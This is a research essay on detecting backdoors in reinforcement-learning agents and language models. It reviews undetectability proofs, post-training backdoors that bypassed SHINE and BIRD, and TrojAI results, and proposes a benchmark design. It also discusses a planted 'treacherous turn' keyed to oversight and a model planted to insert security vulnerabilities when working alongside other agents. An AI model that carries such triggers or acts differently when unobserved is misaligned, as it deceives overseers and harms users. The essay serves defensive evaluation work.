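Benchmark agents usually learn their backdoors from poisoned data, and a newer result suggests that this makes these backdoors easier to study than backdoors in general. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers models that learn a trigger rule only from the labels of poisoned examples. If training teaches the model the rule, a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can recover it by running the same training procedure. An attacker can't use poisoned labels to plant a rule that is too hard to learn from examples.

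Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each input was a list of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023. The easy trigger rule required the number in one secret position to be at least 512. The hard rule required the weighted sum of all 16 numbers, with a secret weight for each, to leave a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024.

With 10,000 triggered examples of the easy rule, the attacker's models distinguished triggers from other inputs with 86 to 94 per cent accuracy, and the defender's models with 85 to 93 per cent. With the hard rule, both sets of models stayed at about 50 per cent, no better than guessing.

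These results concern reconstructing the trigger rule, not detecting whether a backdoor exists. They also assume that the defender already has labelled triggers, which someone who has just downloaded an agent does not. Kaneko therefore tested a defender who had to find likely triggers with an existing search method. The trigger was a set of strings that all had to appear in the text. With one or two strings, this defender needed no more examples than a defender given the true labels. With three to eight strings, it needed roughly three times as many, and with ten it mostly failed.

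If Kaneko is right, a benchmark made only of data-poisoned models contains only backdoors whose triggers a defender could in principle learn. Good scores on it would then be no evidence that a defence works against backdoors that an attacker writes directly into the weights or hides in the random numbers used for training.

### Catching the trigger as it appears

A defender who can't tell whether a model has a backdoor may still notice the trigger when it arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) studied this as a game in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*. The attacker picks a function f, receives a randomly chosen trigger, and then picks a backdoored function that differs from f on the trigger but agrees with f on all but a fraction ε of inputs. The defender receives either f with a random input or the backdoored function with the trigger, and has to tell which.

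With unlimited computing power, the defender's best guaranteed chance of being right is

max(½, 1 − c · VC · ε)

where c stands for a factor that stays within fixed limits. VC is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the largest number of inputs to which the available functions can assign every possible combination of outputs. If VC is 10,000 and the backdoor changes one output in a million, VC · ε is 0.01, so the defender is wrong about 1 per cent of the time if c is close to 1.

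With realistic computing power, whether the defender can win depends on the kind of function. Christiano and colleagues proved that the defender can win efficiently whenever the functions are efficiently learnable. They also proved, under cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient defence exists for the much broader class of all polynomial-size circuits.

The positive results require the trigger to be random. Christiano and colleagues explain that an attacker who chose the trigger could too easily insert an undetectable backdoor. Real attackers and the evaluators who build benchmarks both choose their triggers.

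### Do the proofs apply to agents?

None of these undetectability theorems covers an agent acting in an environment, but the signature construction probably carries over to some agents. An agent that picks from a short list of actions using only the current observation is formally a classifier. Running it for whole episodes means making many queries, and the first step at which it acted differently from the original would again require a forged signature.

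The attacker would need room in the observation to hide a signature. A camera image has plenty, but a 7-by-7 grid-world view contains only 147 small whole numbers. The white-box proofs are harder to transfer because they rely on a layer of random weights, and deep reinforcement learning usually trains every layer. *LoRo-Mark* (2026), a paper on watermarking language-model agents, also concludes that developers can't directly reuse constructions made for classifiers, because agents reason over several steps and call tools.

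Kaneko's result comes closer to covering agents. It extends to language models trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's preferences between answers determine the reward. It is less certain to apply to an agent in a game, because Kaneko assumes that the examples come from a fixed distribution, while the agent's actions change the data it sees.

A run-time defence also has more behaviour to observe in an agent, because doing damage usually takes several bad actions. A signature backdoor that is undetectable while dormant could still be obvious once active.

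### Backdoors added after training

The most direct test on agents is in *Beyond Training-time Poisoning*, where Vyas and colleagues ran SHINE and BIRD on two kinds of trojaned Atari agents. Some had learned their backdoors during training, through TrojDRL's method, and the others had theirs inserted after training. The table gives the average score under attack after each defence was applied.

| Game | SHINE, TrojDRL agent | SHINE, post-training backdoor | BIRD, TrojDRL agent | BIRD, post-training backdoor |
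|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 20.9 | −20.4 | 20.0 | −19.9 |
| Breakout | 330 | 5 | 275 | 17 |
| Space Invaders | 545 | 190 | 548 | 264 |

In Pong, the score under both defences fell from nearly the best possible to nearly the worst. Vyas and colleagues write that the new attack bypassed both defences entirely, which slightly overstates the result in Space Invaders. In that game, the trigger cut the undefended agent's score by 73 per cent. If a normal agent scores about 600, as they say, that leaves about 160, and BIRD recovered roughly a quarter of the loss.

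SHINE was probably installed correctly, since it worked on the TrojDRL agents in this test, even though another group had been unable to reproduce its published Atari results.

BIRD may have failed because it relies on predicted reward, and nobody had rewarded these agents for misbehaving. But SHINE also failed, and it doesn't rely on the value network, so this can't explain both failures.

Defences that monitor the agent's actions may carry over better. PolicyGuard did about as well on Guo and Huang's if-statement backdoors as on ordinary patch triggers. This makes sense, because such monitoring doesn't depend on how the backdoor was inserted. However, Guo and Huang built those agents to test their own method, and nobody has reported running PolicyGuard on the post-training backdoors.

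### Weak backdoors

A defence might also learn to detect only strong backdoors, since evaluators usually discard the weak ones. Reese and colleagues tested this on language models that did not meet TrojAI's entry requirements.

The first group came from a 2023 round in which models answered questions about a text. To enter the round, a trojaned model needed an F1 score above 0.75 on triggered questions, where F1 measures how closely its answers matched the attacker's. Most of the weak models scored between 0.1 and 0.4. The evaluation team ran every detector submitted by March 2024, and the median loss in ROC-AUC was under 0.05. Detectors that did well on the strong models did not lose noticeably more than the others.

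Results were very different in an April 2024 round with larger language models, where four teams' detectors had a perfect ROC-AUC on the official test set. On 12 models with weaker backdoors, some of these detectors kept much of their accuracy and others fell to near guessing. The condition for "weaker" was mild, requiring only that every trigger in the model worked less than 95 per cent of the time.

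Some of that drop is probably chance. The official test set also had just 12 models, and a detector with a true ROC-AUC of 0.9 could easily get a perfect score on so few. But a fall to close to random guessing is hard to explain by chance alone.

The models from the April 2024 round also provide evidence that the way a trojan is planted affects how well it can be detected. The evaluation team trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to identify the trojan behaviour. The probes' best ROC-AUC averaged 0.998 on models whose training examples had the attacker's response directly after the trigger, and 0.865 on models where the response came at a random place after the trigger.

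Across all the models, stronger backdoors were easier for the probes to identify. But within the random-placement group, the relationship was weakly reversed. A benchmark that used only one of these recipes would be misleading about how well probes work and whether backdoor strength matters.

### Clean models that respond as if trojaned

Models can develop weaknesses that look like backdoors without anyone planting them. Reese and colleagues call these natural vulnerabilities. Their example is a classifier of aerial photographs that learns to associate football pitches with schools. It may then mistake a military base with a pitch for a school, and an adversary who knew this could build a pitch to cause this mistake.

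They looked for such models among TrojAI's false alarms. In each of 12 early rounds, they took every team's best detector and listed the clean models that at least half of these detectors got wrong. In nine rounds, these made up 4 to 14 per cent of the clean models, and in the other three there were at most two per round.

In some rounds, the misjudged clean models had received more adversarial training than the other clean models. TrojAI used this training to make the difference between planted triggers and ordinary weaknesses clearer, but it may have made the detectors more likely to flag some clean models.

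A model that several detectors misjudge does not necessarily have a natural vulnerability, so the evaluation team also searched for vulnerabilities directly in traffic-sign classifiers. They optimised patches, similar in size and position to the planted triggers, to make each model misread the signs.

Some of the most effective patches in the trojaned models were rediscoveries of the planted trigger. Once the team removed these, the remaining patches worked about equally well on clean and trojaned models. They were also less reliable than planted triggers, which TrojAI built to work almost every time. Reese and colleagues concluded that the "clean" labels were sound and that natural vulnerabilities had not distorted the programme's scores.

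That conclusion depends on the planted triggers being highly reliable. If a benchmark includes backdoors that work only 60 per cent of the time, some natural vulnerabilities could be just as strong. Behaviour alone would then no longer distinguish backdoored models from clean ones, and "clean" would describe only how a model was made.

The same problem probably affects agents, though the patch experiment covered only image classifiers. Clean agents in Colorful Memory and the robot-car task rarely responded to the planted triggers, but an agent can pass a test with a known trigger much more easily than it can withstand a search for any input that makes it fail. If a detector flags a clean agent because of a real weakness, a benchmark has to count that as a false alarm, even when the warning is useful.

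### A treacherous turn that nobody planted

Some AI safety researchers worry most about backdoors that would arise without an attacker. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "treacherous turn" for what happens when an AI system learns to hide an unwanted goal while people can still stop it, then pursues the goal once they can't. The presence or absence of oversight would act as the trigger.

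TrojAI's evaluation team tried to produce a treacherous turn through ordinary reinforcement learning. They used simple environments in which a signal or another agent served as the observer, and they rewarded the agent for behaving well when observed and differently when unobserved. Reese and colleagues report that no treacherous turn arose naturally. But the team could easily plant similar behaviour by poisoning the training data or having the agent imitate examples.

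The failure to produce a natural treacherous turn is weak evidence that treacherous turns are unlikely, because small agents in simple environments may not be capable of the planning involved. It also means that detection can be tested only on planted treacherous turns, with no natural one for comparison. An agent that worked out for itself when to misbehave might represent the conditions for misbehaving quite differently from one that learned them from poisoned examples.

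### Language-model agents

In October 2024, TrojAI ran a detection round on language models that follow instructions. The evaluation team had by then developed subtler planted behaviours, such as answering a question correctly and then drifting into an advertisement. Entrants had 11 labelled models to learn from and 136 hidden ones to judge. The detectors' ROC-AUC was below 0.6, barely better than guessing. These results are two years old, and TrojAI did not cover language-model agents, which use tools and carry out tasks over many steps.

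Attackers can plant backdoors in language models through reinforcement learning. Reese and colleagues examined a backdoored version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta. The attackers had reversed some of the human preferences used to train its reward model, and reinforcement learning then passed the backdoor on to the language model. The model gave harmful answers when a particular made-up word appeared at the end of a prompt. Kaneko's theorem covers this route, but the experiments used only models trained by supervised fine-tuning.

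*Topology-Conditioned Backdoors* (2026) tested backdoor detection on a model with a planted tendency to insert security vulnerabilities when it inferred that it was working alongside other AI agents. An auditor received 36 unlabelled samples of the model's output, drawn from both single-agent and multi-agent settings. The researchers ran the audit ten times on this model and ten times on a clean one.

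| Auditor's answer | Backdoored model | Clean model |
|---|---|---|
| There is a hidden policy | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| The trigger is the multi-agent setting | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The auditor did only slightly better than chance as a yes-or-no detector, with an ROC-AUC of 0.55. Asking it to name the trigger worked far better, and a user could check the answer by giving the model the same tasks with and without that trigger.

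This test favoured the auditor, because the samples already included the setting that activated the backdoor. Someone auditing an unfamiliar agent would not know which settings to try. All ten runs also examined the same two models, so they measure how consistent the auditor is, not how often it would be right about a new model. Reliable detection of backdoors in language-model agents, including those trained by reinforcement learning, is therefore still unproven.

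### What a failed test is worth

The objection to planted backdoors applies mainly to good scores. If a defence misses a backdoor that the evaluator has planted and checked, an attacker could exploit the same gap, whatever other backdoors look like. Testing on a model known to be clean can also expose a failure, and without such a model the auditor's ten correct answers would have looked impressive.

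If a detector catches all 24 trojaned agents in a benchmark, its true miss rate on agents of that kind is below about 12 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. This result gives no upper limit on its miss rate for backdoors planted in a different way.

Testing another 24 agents made with the same recipe would lower the 12 per cent to 6 but provide no evidence about other recipes. Testing even a few agents with post-training backdoors would have been enough to reveal the problem with BIRD and SHINE.

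## A worked benchmark design

The benchmark below is an invented example. It uses the four TrojAI environments because Ashcraft and colleagues published how often training succeeds in each, so we can estimate how much training the benchmark would require. None of the four has an opponent or a camera image, so the first additions would be a two-player game and an Atari game.

Each environment has 65 hidden trojaned agents and 65 hidden clean ones. The trojaned agents come in five groups of 13, and each agent has its own trigger where the environment allows it.

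| Group | Trigger | How the backdoor gets in |
|---|---|---|
| Altered numbers | Every number in the observation changes | Poisoned copies with a changed reward |
| Single pattern | An in-distribution pattern in one observation | Poisoned copies with a changed reward |
| Sequence | In-distribution events spread over several steps | Poisoned copies with a changed reward |
| Bad simulator | An in-distribution pattern in one observation | A malicious simulator, with the true reward |
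| Post-training | An in-distribution pattern in one observation | Changes to a finished clean agent |

The other four groups each differ from the single-pattern group in one main respect, so a lower score on one of them suggests a cause. (The sequence group also needs networks with memory.)

### Holding out whole groups

The simplest test, fitting a detector to a random half of the agents and scoring it on the rest, would be a poor measure of how well it detects unfamiliar kinds of backdoor. With groups of 13, about six or seven agents from every group would end up in the training half, so every kind of backdoor in the test half would also have appeared in training.

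Huster and colleagues tuned their weight classifier by repeatedly holding out a random tenth of the training models. The classifier still did poorly in the object detection round, where the test models had unfamiliar triggers. All seven versions had a cross-entropy between 0.71 and 1.14, worse than predicting a probability of 0.5 for every model. The worst versions often gave a high probability to the wrong label.

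The benchmark should therefore hold out each environment, trigger family and insertion method from the training data in turn. A single held-out test is not enough, because the result can depend on the direction of transfer. On Huster and colleagues' fully connected clothing networks, the sorted classifier scored 0.83 when transferring from the watermark trigger to the checkerboard and 1.00 in the opposite direction.

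The evaluator can enforce these splits by retraining each detector on the permitted agents, which TrojAI already required official submissions to support. To hold out LavaWorld, the evaluator retrains the detector on agents from the other three environments. A classifier tied to one network's layers will not run on agents from the fourth, and the evaluator should report this failure because someone with a new task would have the same problem.

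Random splits are also becoming too easy in these environments. The best entries scored 1.00 on both LavaWorld and Randomized LavaWorld, so a better entry could not score higher.

### Why not to pool the scores

Putting all the agents into one list and calculating a single ROC-AUC can give a misleading result, as the invented scores below show.

| Environment | Clean agents' scores | Trojaned agents' scores | ROC-AUC |
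|---|---|---|---|
| LavaWorld | 0.05, 0.10 | 0.15, 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Randomized LavaWorld | 0.30, 0.35 | 0.40, 0.45 | 1.00 |
| Colorful Memory | 0.55, 0.60 | 0.65, 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Modified Safety Gymnasium | 0.80, 0.85 | 0.90, 0.95 | 1.00 |
| All 16 agents together | | | 0.625 |

The detector separates trojaned agents from clean ones perfectly within every environment, but it gives higher scores in some environments than in others. The two trojaned LavaWorld agents outscore only the two clean LavaWorld agents, which gives 4 correct pairs. The trojaned agents in the other environments add 8, 12 and 16, for a total of 40 correct pairs out of 64.

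Unequal numbers of trojaned and clean agents make this worse. Suppose one environment has nine trojaned agents and one clean agent, and another has one trojaned agent and nine clean ones. If a detector separates the two classes perfectly within each environment but scores every agent in the second environment higher than any in the first, the pooled ROC-AUC is 0.19. Pooling can also make a bad detector look good. If a detector scores agents at random within each environment but scores every agent in the first environment higher than any in the second, its pooled ROC-AUC is 0.90.

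The pooled score is useful for checking whether a single alarm threshold works for every task, which would matter to someone screening a mixed repository. The benchmark can report this score separately, as long as each environment has equal numbers of clean and trojaned agents.

The same problem can arise inside an environment if the groups use different networks. Each group of 13 trojaned agents therefore gets its own 13 matched clean agents, and the environment's score is the average of the five groups' ROC-AUCs.

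### How many agents

An ROC-AUC of 0.95 has a standard error of 0.020 with 65 agents of each kind, by Hanley and McNeil's formula, which gives a 95 per cent interval of about 0.91 to 0.99. Averaging five comparisons, each with 13 agents of each kind, gives almost the same precision, because each comparison has a standard error of about 0.046 and averaging five divides that by √5, to about 0.020.

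This is enough to distinguish a detector at 0.95 from one at 0.85, but not from one at 0.93 unless their scores on the same agents are strongly correlated.

### What the agents would cost

Dividing 65 by the published yields, and rounding up, gives the number of training runs.

| Environment | Runs for 65 trojaned agents | Runs for 65 clean agents |
|---|---|---|
| LavaWorld | 121 | 71 |
| Randomized LavaWorld | 487 | 65 |
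| Colorful Memory | 97 | 130 |
| Modified Safety Gymnasium | 66 | 65 |
| Total | 771 | 331 |

The figure of 771 runs is a minimum, because a usable agent must pass the ordinary test as well as the triggered one. If passing one test were independent of passing the other in Randomized LavaWorld, the 487 runs needed there would rise to about 580. For Colorful Memory, the published counts are consistent with anywhere from 97 to 122 runs.

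The yields also come from poisoned copies and mostly from triggers that fit in one observation. Nobody has published yields in these environments for the sequence, bad-simulator or post-training groups. The post-training group may take less compute because it starts from trained agents, but sequences could easily be harder to learn than a single pattern.

The number of runs is a poor measure of the computing power needed. A LavaWorld run used at most 5 million frames, so 192 runs need less than a billion. Colorful Memory needed hundreds of millions of frames per run. Even at 100 million each, its 227 runs would take 22.7 billion frames, over 20 times as many as LavaWorld. An evaluator with limited computing power might save more of it by shrinking Colorful Memory than by dropping Randomized LavaWorld, which has the worst yield.

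### Many kinds of backdoor or many copies of one

With 65 trojaned agents per environment, the evaluator could plant one kind of backdoor in all of them or each of five kinds in 13 agents, depending on the question the benchmark is meant to answer.

Suppose a detector's true ROC-AUC varies from one kind of backdoor to another with a standard deviation τ. If the evaluator tests k kinds, each with a standard error s, and uses the average to estimate how the detector does across all kinds, the standard error of that estimate is

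√( τ²/k + s²/k )

If τ = 0.10, testing 65 agents of one kind gives an s of 0.020 and a result of 0.102, while splitting the 65 evenly among five kinds gives an s of 0.046 and a result of 0.049. With only one kind, adding more agents can never bring the result below 0.10.

The five kinds are not a random sample of all backdoors, because the evaluator can only plant backdoors that somebody has invented. The formula assumes they are, so it understates the uncertainty in both cases. The comparison still favours breadth, and the collapse of BIRD and SHINE on post-training backdoors suggests that τ can be large.

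Small groups of agents are enough to reveal a collapse in detection. With 13 trojaned and 13 clean agents, a fall from 0.95 to 0.5 is more than three standard errors. But groups this small can't show that one detector is slightly better than another on sequence triggers, so a researcher whose claim is about sequence triggers should use the whole budget on those.

Using many more than five kinds would be a mistake. With 13 kinds, there would be only five agents of each, and one badly trained agent could make a working defence look as if it had failed.

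### Clean agents that make the test fair

Reese and colleagues describe ordinary errors and overall accuracy as major confounders in trojan detection, because a model that keeps getting one category wrong may be trojaned or just badly trained. TrojAI tried to reduce the problem by making its models as accurate as possible. In an agent benchmark, the clean agents also have to match the trojaned ones in architecture, training length and benign return.

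Matching all three at once is difficult. A clean agent has only the ordinary task to learn, so it may reach the target return early and may then exceed it if trained for as long as the trojaned agent. The evaluator can train several clean agents for the full length and keep the one whose return is closest to the target, but this takes more than the 331 runs above.

A quick way to check whether the two groups of agents are well matched is to rank the agents by benign return alone and treat that ranking as a detector, then do the same with training length. With 65 agents of each kind, a random ranking has an expected ROC-AUC of 0.5, with a standard error of 0.05. If either ranking scores above about 0.6 or below about 0.4, the groups are not well matched, and a real detector might be relying on the same difference.

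**Harmless rare patterns.** A further 30 clean agents per environment see a rare pattern but always get the ordinary reward. These agents expose detectors that respond to unusual training data. The near-trigger copies of Colorful Memory are a good model for them. They would take about 153 runs across the four environments. If a detector flags none of the 30 in an environment, its true false-alarm rate on such agents in that environment is below about 10 per cent.

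A harder version would give the pattern a legitimate meaning. For example, a particular wall colour could be the signal for the agent to stop and wait. This agent has a hidden rule in the same sense as a trojaned one, and the only difference is that its user asked for the rule. A detector that examines only the weights cannot detect that difference, so these agents should not count towards its main score.

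Agents with weak backdoors pass the ordinary test but respond to their triggers only some of the time, say in 20 to 90 per cent of episodes. Failed training runs produce these agents, so collecting them takes little extra work. In Randomized LavaWorld, 487 runs would leave 422 agents that failed the triggered test, though some will have no backdoor. The benchmark should plot detection against attack success for these agents and exclude them from the main score.

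Each agent in the post-training group starts as a finished clean agent. The benchmark must not include that original, because a detector could compare the two.

### What to publish and what to hide

TrojAI has already released enough labelled agents for developers to work with. Its four training sets contain 588 agents. When these are split by network size, Colorful Memory and Modified Safety Gymnasium have only about 20 to 24 agents per size, fewer than the 50 or so that Huster and colleagues generally needed. But Reese and colleagues also count 396 leftover agents for Colorful Memory and 240 for Modified Safety Gymnasium. The Modified Safety Gymnasium leftovers are probably sound, since almost every run in that environment succeeded.

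All of these public agents learned their backdoors from poisoned copies, so the bad-simulator and post-training groups are automatically held out as long as nobody publishes examples of them.

The test agents stay on the evaluator's server, as in TrojAI, but this alone does not keep their labels secret. An entrant could submit a program that gives one agent a score of 1 and every other agent 0. A leaderboard that published one ROC-AUC for all 130 agents in an environment would then show 0.508 if that agent was trojaned and 0.492 if it was clean. At two submissions a day, the entrant could learn every label in 65 days.

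Reese and colleagues found no sign that the teams they examined had extracted information like this, but it is easy to prevent. Entrants can debug their programs on the public agents as often as they like, and the evaluator scores each team on the hidden agents only once a year.

Many defences for agents also need to run the environment, so the server has to provide a simulator. It should be the clean version, because the code for the poisoned version contains the trigger.

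Each year the evaluator publishes the old test agents and trains new ones with new triggers. The evaluator should also run last year's best detectors on the new agents, because otherwise higher scores could reflect either better detectors or easier agents.

### What to report

The main result is a table with one row per environment and one column per group, showing the number of agents and an interval for each score. Each row should also give the share of trojaned agents caught at a fixed false-alarm rate. With 65 clean agents, 5 per cent is about the lowest useful rate, because it allows only three false alarms. Detectors that could not run on an environment get a blank, not a score of 0.5.

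The worst result matters to a user because an attacker can choose the kind of backdoor. But the lowest of many noisy scores is usually too low. Suppose a detector's true ROC-AUC is 0.95 in all 20 combinations of environment and group. If each score has a standard error of 0.046, the lowest will average about 0.86 through chance alone. The lowest of the four environment scores would be about 0.93. The benchmark should report the score for the worst environment as its main result, and retest the worst group on fresh agents before drawing conclusions from it.

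Each entry should state what its detector had access to, such as the agent's weights, its value network, the simulator, clean episodes or labelled agents. Readers can then compare detectors that had the same access.

Entries should also give the computing time and the number of simulated steps per agent. Reese and colleagues suggest measuring memory and the number of arithmetic operations as well, since more accurate defences often need more computing resources. They also propose using a defence that needs few resources to pick out suspicious cases for one that needs more. Judging whether such a combination is worthwhile requires figures for the resources used.

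### How image and language-model benchmarks make these choices

*BackdoorBench* (2024) is much broader than any agent benchmark could be at these yields. It implements 20 attacks and 32 defences for image classifiers in one codebase, and covers four datasets, four model types and five poisoning ratios. Even for image classifiers, the published evaluation includes only 11,492 attack-defence pairings, less than a quarter of the 51,200 possible combinations.

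*BackdoorBench*'s shared codebase is worth copying. *BackdoorBench* attributes unreliable comparisons partly to the difficulty of implementing and reproducing published methods, and the failed attempt to reproduce SHINE's Atari results shows that agent research has the same problem.

Testing a fixed series of poisoning ratios works less well in reinforcement learning than with a fixed image dataset, where an evaluator can poison 1 per cent of the images, then 5 per cent, and compare the results. In TrojAI's agent environments, each backdoor tended to have its own best ratio, so a fixed series would produce many agents with no working backdoor. It makes more sense to set a target attack success rate and record the poisoning ratio that achieved it.

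The 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, a competition on image classifiers, covered few settings with many models each. Huster and colleagues describe four tasks, each with one architecture and 250 labelled training models, half of them trojaned. Producing that many trojaned agents in Randomized LavaWorld would take at least 936 runs.

That competition also released its test models without labels. If a benchmark released agents this way, anyone with a simulator could use unlimited computing time on each one.

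The models in TrojAI's language-model rounds are closer to agents in the compute they take to train. Reese and colleagues report that the evaluation team trained 209 models for the April 2024 round and used 24 of them, 12 in the training set and 12 in the test set. Neither that round nor the October 2024 detection round had a separate holdout set. If half of the 12 test models were trojaned, a score of 0.95 would have had a standard error of about 0.07.

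The evaluation team fine-tuned all the language models from existing ones, so a detector can often compare a model with its original. In four of the five groups here, the agents train from scratch, so there is no original to compare them with.

A language model's completions can also reveal its trigger. One trigger in the April 2024 round was the phrase "mercury laboratory thermometer". A model trained on it would complete the phrase when given only the first word, because those words appeared together so often in its fine-tuning data. A reinforcement learning agent outputs actions, not observations, so a defender can't prompt it to complete its trigger and has to search for the trigger in the environment.
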